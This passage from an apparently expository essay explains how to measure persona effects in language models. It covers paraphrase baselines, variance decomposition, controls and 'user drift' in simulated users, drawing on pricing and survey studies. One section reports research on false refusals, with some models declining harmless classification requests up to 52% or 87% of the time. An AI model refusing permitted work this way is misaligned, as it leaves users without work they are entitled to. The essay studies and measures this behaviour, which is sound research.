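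Priest also tried to remove the persona by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite every version in one plain style. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps by about 90%, but it reversed Jev's age and education gaps. It also did not make the scores for different versions of a complaint detectably more alike. Standardising a text is another way of paraphrasing it, so it introduces its own incidental differences in wording.

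### Checking that facts matter and stay the same

A system that ignored the complaints would also have small persona gaps. To rule this out, Priest used a *positive control*, a change that should affect the result. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. The difference in results between the two edits was 49 times the largest persona gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

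The last multiple is so large because GPT-5-mini's largest persona gap was only about 0.003, not because the model was the most sensitive to facts. The edits moved its average decision by 1.28 on the 0-to-2 scale, less than the 1.58 for GPT-4o-mini. The multiples also depend on how drastic the edits are, and a documented bank error is a strong reason to pay.

The opposite risk is that a rewrite changes a fact along with the style. Priest had two other models compare GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of 40 complaints with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for a change that could affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. Both models detected at least 98% of the deliberate edits, but they often disagreed about the ordinary rewrites, and both flagged the same rewrite in only 1.8% of cases.

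Altered facts do not seem to explain most of the instability. After Priest excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged, the rate of differing monetary decisions fell only from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. Jev's result could also fit a much larger fall. The audit did not cover GPT-5-mini's rewrites, so some of the 47% could still come from facts that one rewriter changed and the other kept.

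### From decisions to free text

Priest's outcomes are choices among three remedies, and the prompt gives the historical frequency of each, so the percentages may not apply to essays or advice. The method still applies, because an analyst can score any property of a free text and divide its variation in the same way, but each property will have its own percentages.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers per prompt. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in the answers' originality but only 4% of the variation in their number of ideas. Sampling noise explained 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas.

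Minor rewordings of the researchers' basic prompt had little effect on originality, while telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet greatly increased originality in several models. This suggests that persona matters more than wording, but the researchers reworded only the basic prompt and tested only one version of the persona. Prompts that asked for unusual ideas without mentioning a persona also increased originality, so the request for creativity may matter more than the persona.

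A persona can explain most of the variation in results when its description states the trait the researchers measure. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to act as people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. The models wrote stories about a working day, and three of the seven then rated the symptoms in every story from 0 to 36, without seeing the persona instructions. Persona explained 89.5% of the variation in ratings, repeated runs explained 7.2%, and the choice among three wordings explained 0.6%.

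Even here, wording mattered for the moderate persona. Its stories had an average rating of 17.6 when the prompt described the symptoms in words and 13.4 when it used a numerical scale. That gap of 4.2 points is almost as large as the 4.4 points between the average moderate and high personas. The overall share for wording is small partly because the low and high personas are so far apart, at 0.35 and 20 points. The numerical scale also slightly raised the high persona's ratings, and such opposite shifts cancel in an analysis that assumes each wording has the same effect on all personas.

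### Three ways to describe a native speaker

In tests of language personas, the trait and the outcome are less closely linked. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, asked eight models for advice on 600 everyday conflicts. In one condition, the model answered in English after a sentence such as "You are a native Korean speaker." In the other, it answered a translated question in Korean, and the researchers had the answer translated into English. The persona answers contained less practical guidance, such as concrete steps and likely consequences, than the native-language answers. When the models had to choose one course of action, they chose confrontation 32% of the time with the persona and 29% in the native language.

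Won and Hu then repeated the comparison with two more wordings, one adding that the speaker had grown up using the language and the other that the speaker currently used it. They tested 100 questions in twelve languages on two models. Of 17 measures of style, 14 differed in the same direction under all three wordings, and the other three had shown no significant difference. All eight measures of guidance were lower with the persona under every wording. The size and significance of many effects varied, however. For example, the persona's answers were less emotionally expressive and less attentive to relationships, but these differences shrank when the prompt said the speaker currently used the language.

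This is good evidence that the directions do not depend on one exact sentence, but the test was narrow. All three versions begin with the same statement, and the researchers compared the English answers from each version with translated ones. The difference between writing in English and translating from another language would therefore appear under any wording of the persona. A comparison with English answers that had no persona avoids this problem. In that comparison, adding the original persona sentence lowered the combined guidance score by about one standard deviation. A control such as "You are a native English speaker" could show whether any statement of identity has a similar effect.

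Larger changes to the way a prompt expresses a persona can have much larger effects. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models describe themselves as members of different demographic groups. When the prompt used the form "Think of a Hispanic woman," 98.8% of one model's self-descriptions for Hispanic personas were not in English. When the prompt gave the same identity through interview questions and answers, all of them were in English. Switching between two slightly different phrasings of the same format did not significantly change how unevenly the models stereotyped the groups. A paraphrase baseline that used only slight rephrasings would not have shown the effect of the format.

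### Refusals that need both a persona and an open question

A persona and a wording can also have an effect together that neither has alone. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. They asked 16 open models how a person from one of 15 groups would classify a text, for example as offensive or not. Nine prompt templates combined three phrasings with three answer formats. The choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the template.

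This ranking depends on the models in the study. On the offensiveness task, a 2023 model refused 87% of the time and a later one never refused, so the choice of model was bound to explain a lot. Someone who compares personas on a single model needs the ranking for that model. The researchers ran everything at temperature zero, so they did not measure sampling noise.

The template came last but still had a sizable effect. One template asked whether a person from the group would classify the text in a certain way, while another began by stating that such a person would label it. In the researchers' regression, the second phrasing reduced the odds of a refusal to about a fifth. Naming a transgender woman instead of an atheist roughly quadrupled the odds.

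For Qwen1.5-32B, the effect of a persona depended on the answer format. On the offensiveness task, it never refused when the prompt mentioned no persona. With a persona, it refused 17% of the time overall and 52% when the prompt left the form of the answer open. Only a third of the prompts were open, so they account for practically all of its refusals. A study would have found a large persona effect in this model if it had used only open prompts, and almost none if it had told the model to answer only with a label.

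### How many wordings, and how many answers to each

Comparing personas therefore requires several wordings of each persona and several answers to each wording. Repeating one prompt measures only sampling noise, a point that *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes about the instructions given to judges. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends at least three paraphrases, along with repeated sampling.

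For a single question, suppose we use *W* separate wordings for each persona and collect *S* answers to each wording. The standard error of the gap between two personas is

√( 2 × ( σ²_w / W + σ²_s / (W × S) ) ),

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and σ_s is the standard deviation between answers to the same wording. The table applies this to the refund example, where σ_w is 10 points and σ_s is 50, with about 1,000 answers per persona.

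| Wordings per persona | Answers per wording | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14.3 points |
| 3 | 333 | 8.5 points |
| 20 | 50 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 points |

Three wordings can show that wording matters, but they are too few to average out its effect. Using 1,000 wordings with one answer each would give the most precise estimate of the gap. But an analyst needs at least two answers to the same wording to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. Similarly, Priest would have needed a second rewrite by the same model to divide the 39%.

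Both personas should appear in the same set of sentence frames, such as "You are a …" and "Think of a …", so that any effect a frame has on both personas cancels out when they are compared. It also helps to write new wordings for each question, as Priest did for each complaint. If every prompt uses the same sentence, such as "You are a nurse", the quirks of that wording can affect every answer, and adding more questions will not average them out.

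The wordings also have to express the same persona. Messing requires variants of a prompt to measure the same thing and keep the task and answer format constant. By that standard, "Ms. Garcia" and "a Hispanic woman" are not simple paraphrases, because the name only hints at what the description states. An analyst who includes both should treat them as two formats, reword each, and report the results separately.

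A permutation test should shuffle whole wordings between the personas, keeping all the answers to a wording together. With three separate wordings per persona, a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.1. With four, the minimum is about 0.03.

The report should then give the typical difference between two answers to the same prompt, between two wordings of the same persona, and between two personas. It should also give the average gap between the personas, with its direction and confidence interval. Priest's 0.04% would look negligible without the evidence that older styles consistently received slightly better remedies.

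Even a careful measurement made with one wording may not apply to another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how strongly 57 personal attributes, such as tolerance of risk, shifted a model's choice between two answers. They also estimated how much the model's later training had amplified each shift. The amplification factors for two wordings had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, mainly because they shared a high average. After the researchers subtracted that average, the similarity fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. In all six pairs of models they tested, factors estimated for the new wording predicted the answers to new questions better than rescaled factors from the old wording.

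## Simulated users: when changing the prompt changes who is speaking

Companies and researchers use language models as *simulated users*. They give a model a short persona, such as "a 30-year-old man", and ask how this person would respond to a product, a price or a chatbot. To compare two chatbots, they put the same persona in a conversation with each one and treat the difference in answers as the result of a randomised trial. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the model may be portraying a different person in each condition, even though the persona's wording is the same.

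### One persona, two people

Suppose the chatbots are two health coaches, one that discusses exercise in technical terms and one that keeps to generalities. The model playing the 30-year-old man has to continue each conversation plausibly. People who discuss their training in technical terms are often serious athletes, so the model may play an athlete with the technical coach and someone less active with the other. Both portrayals fit the persona, which mentions only age and sex.

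In a trial with human participants, each person is or isn't an athlete before the trial begins, and random assignment spreads the athletes evenly between the coaches, on average. A simulated user has no fixed traits beyond the stated ones. The model infers the rest from the whole prompt, which includes the condition, so changing the condition can also change the inferred traits. Lin and colleagues call this *user drift*. They trace it to the training data, which mostly record what people did in situations they had partly chosen, so a situation is evidence about the person in it.

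Two formulas express the problem. Let L stand for the stated traits, X for the whole person including the unstated traits, A for the condition and Y for the answer. A randomised trial estimates

E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | L),

which averages the answers in condition *a* over a fixed population. The simulation instead gives

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | A = a, L).

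Only the last factor differs. In the simulation, the mix of people depends on the condition.

Suppose that ordinary users are satisfied 80% of the time and athletes 50% of the time, whichever coach they have. With the general coach, 30% of the simulated users are athletes, and with the technical coach, 60% are. The average satisfaction is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 with the general coach, and

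0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 with the technical coach.

Satisfaction falls by 9 percentage points, although neither kind of user cares which coach they have.

Drift can also hide a real effect. If the technical coach raised everyone's satisfaction by 0.09, both averages would be 0.71 and the coaches would appear equally good. In general, the observed difference is the true effect plus the difference caused by drift, which can be positive or negative.

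### What a price implies

Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrated the problem earlier in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They told GPT-4 that it was a customer looking at a 12-pack of Coca-Cola and asked how likely it was to buy at various prices. The answer did not change between $2 and $4. Across 40 kinds of product, a 1% rise in price reduced simulated purchases by only about 0.14%, while studies of real sales typically find reductions of 1.8 to 3%.

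The researchers then asked the model about details the prompt had not specified. As the price of Coca-Cola rose, so did the price the model gave for Pepsi. Its answers about past prices, prices at nearby stores and the temperature outside also changed. These associations may be realistic, since a shop that charges more for Coca-Cola probably charges more for Pepsi too. But a customer who expects Pepsi to be expensive too has less reason to switch, which could make demand look insensitive to price.

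In a revised version of the paper, Gui and Toubia (2025) compared a simulation with an experiment on people. They asked 991 US residents whether they would buy each of 40 products, at prices chosen at random between zero and twice the regular price. GPT-4o mini answered the same question 50 times for each product at each of 11 prices. The share of yes answers from people fell as the price rose, while the share from the model first rose and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

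The reason may be that, in its other answers, the model gave the product fewer days until its expiry date when the price was lower, so a very cheap product could have seemed a bad buy. The researchers did not test this explanation separately. The human answers are also an imperfect benchmark, because they record what people said they would buy rather than what they bought.

Gui and Toubia argue that better models alone will not solve the problem, because the prompt is ambiguous. "The product is priced at $8" could introduce a question about what a customer would do if the shop set the price at $8, or about what customers do when the price happens to be $8, which may involve a more expensive shop or a richer neighbourhood. These questions have different answers, so a single answer can't be right for both.

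### Traits that the condition cannot change

Nobody can list all the traits a model infers, so Lin and colleagues look for drift indirectly. They use *negative control outcomes*, which the condition cannot affect. Any change in these outcomes must therefore have another cause. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term in epidemiology, borrowing the idea from laboratory scientists. These scientists repeat an experiment without its key ingredient to check that the effect disappears.

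After each conversation, the researcher can ask the simulated user's race. A health coach cannot change anyone's race, so if the distribution of answers differs between coaches, the model is portraying different populations. Lin and colleagues calculate the total variation distance between these distributions for each persona, then average the results.

A good negative control is a trait that the experimental condition would not affect in a real experiment but that is related to the unstated traits that drift. Race may not meet the second requirement. Suppose a racial group makes up 40% of the athletes the model portrays and 30% of the ordinary users. When the share of athletes rises from 30% to 60%, the group's share of all users rises only from 33% to 36%. A researcher who checked only race could easily miss the drift, while asking whether the user trains for competitions might reveal nearly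 all of it.

Controls that are closely related to the outcome often fail the first test. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues gave simulated survey respondents a statement for or against prioritizing border security. The controls included a question about how much priority the government should give to dealing with terrorism. One statement cited national security, so it could also change a real person's answer about terrorism. A shift in that answer is therefore weaker evidence of drift than a shift in the respondents' race.

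Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls* points out that a control may change because of some other source of bias, or stay the same because opposing biases cancel out. Refusals cause another problem in simulations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B often declined to answer personal questions in some settings, and Lin and colleagues recorded these refusals as "Unknown". If a model refuses every time, the distance is zero whatever population it is portraying.

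As with other estimates of this distance, the baseline is above zero. For an evenly split yes-or-no trait without drift, it is about 0.10 with 30 answers per condition and about 0.25 with five. Lin and colleagues collected 30 answers per condition for most models and five for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Adding traits to the persona

Once a researcher has found drift, the obvious remedy is to state more of the user's traits so that the model has less to infer. Lin and colleagues do this in rounds:

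1. Run both conditions many times for each persona and measure the negative controls.
2. If the average distance is above a threshold, ask the simulated users about some further traits, such as religion.
3. For each persona, pick one set of these answers at random from the two conditions combined, and add it to the persona in both conditions.
4. Repeat until the distance falls below the threshold or the budget runs out.

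In the coach example, the procedure would involve asking users whether they are serious athletes. 30% of users with one coach and 60% with the other would say yes, so about 45% of the new personas would be serious athletes. Both coaches would then have an average satisfaction of 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.665, and the false effect would disappear.

The researchers tested this in three settings. One was a survey whose main question was how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, a recommendation chatbot spoke either favourably or unfavourably about a book or a film, and the simulated user then said how likely they were to read or watch it. Every persona started with only an age and a sex. Most models simulated 100 users with 30 trials each, but Gemini 3 Flash simulated only 10 users with 5 trials each, so its results are much less certain.

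Before the remedy, the controls differed substantially between conditions in all three settings, but the amount varied by model. Google's Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, drifted most in the survey, while the others drifted by similar amounts. With films, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B barely drifted. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models drift less because they infer less from a conversation, which fits the film results but not the survey results.

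The remedy reduced drift in the survey. With the chatbots, it worked best for the larger Gemma 4 31B, clearly reducing the distance for both books and films. It also clearly reduced the distance for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 4B with books, and for both versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with films. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no improvement with the chatbots.

For several models in the survey, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the distance rose at first, when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. It fell only when they added religion and then answers to questions about the topic itself, such as whether the user worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. Researchers who build personas usually state general demographic traits like the ones that increased the distance.

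Adding a trait to the persona can increase drift if two shifts had been cancelling each other. Suppose one condition makes the simulated users richer and more urban, and the model associates wealth with voting Republican and city life with voting Democratic. The two shifts may leave the share of Republicans unchanged. If the persona states the user's income, only the shift towards cities remains, and the share of Republicans falls.

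A smaller distance can also be misleading, because it may partly reflect more uniform answers. Adding detail to a persona may make its answers more predictable, which lowers the distance that chance alone produces. With 30 answers per condition, the baseline of 0.10 drops to about 0.04 if the trait is split 95 to 5. Shuffling the answers between conditions and recomputing the distance in each round would separate this effect from a real drop in the difference between conditions, but the procedure compares the distance with a fixed threshold.

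Some of the added traits may also be part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. After reading the statement about border security, the simulated users answered a survey question about whether US borders are currently secure. If the statement would persuade real people that the borders are insecure, that belief is one way it changes their priorities. Stating the same belief in both conditions removes this part of the effect, so the measured effect is too small. A question about the user's mood in the book and film experiments has the same problem, because a gloomy conversation could change that mood.

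Lin and colleagues found that the estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then settled, and they take this as a sign that drift had distorted the first estimates. This is suggestive, but blocking a real effect or changing the overall population could produce the same pattern. In the survey, some of Gemma 4 31B's negative controls, averaged over both conditions, changed as the researchers added traits, so the simulated population in the later rounds may differ from the one in the first.

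### Details that take over the decision

Stating a trait or a price in the prompt can also give it more weight than it would have in life, an effect that researchers who study people call *focalism*. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink at $8.26, their simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less, and never when it cost more. Real customers often don't notice the price of the alternative, and those who do may still prefer one brand. An analyst studying people can measure a trait and adjust for it afterwards without drawing attention to it, but in a simulation the trait has to go into the prompt, where it can influence the decision.

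Gui and Toubia tested how this extra detail affects accuracy, using a separate panel of people who had completed the same pricing study and many psychological tests. They compared simulated and real purchase rates while adding traits to the personas. With 14 demographic traits, the average error was 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut it to 9.7 points. As they added more traits, such as risk aversion, numeracy and attitudes to the environment, the error rose again, reaching 19.3 points with all 30. This shows that more detail can make simulations less accurate, but not which traits raised the error, because the researchers added them in only one order.

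It is also hard to state that someone has no preference. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and checked whether unrelated choices also changed, such as the choice between a bright orange phone case and a grey one. They used exact probabilities from five open models, which avoided sampling noise, and counted a shift when the total variation distance was above 0.15.

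When the persona stated a definite colour preference, changing the user's attitude to risk shifted the unrelated choice of colour in at most 3.6% of 477 test situations. When the persona said the user had no preference, the choice shifted in 38 to 76% of them, depending on the model. A model passed if it chose each option at the same rate for cautious and bold users, even if that rate wasn't half. A definite preference leaves little room for anything else to affect the choice, but many real people don't care what colour their phone case is.

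This drift can distort an effect researchers care about. In another experiment, simulated users chose between two investment funds with differently coloured brochures. According to the prompt, the user had no colour preference and the colours were random. Being bold rather than cautious raised the probability of choosing the riskier fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, and by 69.5 points when it had the muted one. This average gap came from three of the five models, and the other two showed almost none.

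At least 97% of the time, two of the models with large gaps correctly reported that the user had no colour preference. A direct question about a trait can therefore get the right answer even when the trait's influence on choices drifts. Negative controls could miss this drift too, since they also rely on asking the simulated user.

Ren and colleagues reduced the drift by 72 to 88% by preventing the models from using the description of risk attitude while comparing the options. But this also removed nearly all of the description's effect on the choices it was supposed to influence, because the drift and the intended effect arose through the same internal route.

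### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia remove the ambiguity by *unblinding* the simulation. In the prompt, they tell the model that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. A high price is then no longer evidence that the shop is expensive.

Unblinding reduced the error for every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. Both errors are large. The original simulation did worse than always guessing a purchase rate of 50%, which can never be wrong by more than 50 points.

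The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The error was 13.4 points with ordinary prompts throughout and 11.3 points with unblinded ones. They also tried adding Amazon purchase records to the training data, which meant adding no cases of someone deciding not to buy. This raised the error to 23.3 points with ordinary prompts but only to 12.0 with unblinded ones, perhaps because the unblinded prompts helped the model distinguish the experiment from the sales records.

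However, the two prompts differ in the role they give the model as well as in how they describe the experiment. The model is a customer in the ordinary prompt and an expert in predicting customer behaviour in the unblinded one. This change of role might explain part of the improvement. Testing a third prompt, with the expert role but no mention of randomisation, would show how much the role contributes.

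Unblinding also makes the simulation less realistic. Experimenters usually keep human participants blind so that the situation resembles ordinary life and nobody tries to give the answer that the researchers want. The unblinded model predicts how a customer would fill in a survey instead of playing a customer in a shop. Gui and Toubia noted in 2023 that the result also applies only to the design that the prompt describes, so announcing a different price range could change it.

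### A correct description with the wrong cause

The difference between two groups of texts is real even when the simulated user drifts. In the coaching example, satisfaction is 9 points lower with the technical coach, and anyone who runs the same prompts again should find about the same gap. D(h) = −0.09, in the notation used at the start, is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that the technical coach makes an otherwise identical person less satisfied. Nakajima (2026) makes the same distinction in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, which uses a panel of 16 personas playing strategic games. Using the same persona in two conditions measures a contrast between prompts, which may not be the effect on one stable person.

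A paraphrase baseline does not remove this problem. If we wrote "$8" as "eight dollars" or rearranged the sentence, the price would still suggest an expensive shop, so the shift would appear under every wording and look like a reliable effect of price. Rewording tests only whether the effect depends on the phrasing, so we use negative controls to test whether the person or the surroundings have changed as well.

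Accurate prediction also does not show that a simulation has isolated a cause. Gui and Toubia cite work by Luke Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 US studies correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, although the predicted effects were too large. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) argues that such successes are compatible with simulated respondents' failures, because matching an observed outcome is a different task from identifying the process that produced it.

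For someone who only wants to know how the texts differ, the drift may be the most interesting finding. The name Maria in the Houston stories is similar. Its frequency correctly describes what the model writes about each city, but it isn't evidence that moving to Houston changes a doctor's name. An analyst comparing the two coaches could propose that users talk more like serious athletes with the technical coach, then check this description on held-out conversations. If it holds, the next step is to state in both prompts whether the user is an athlete, run the comparison separately for each kind of user, and see whether any gap in satisfaction remains.
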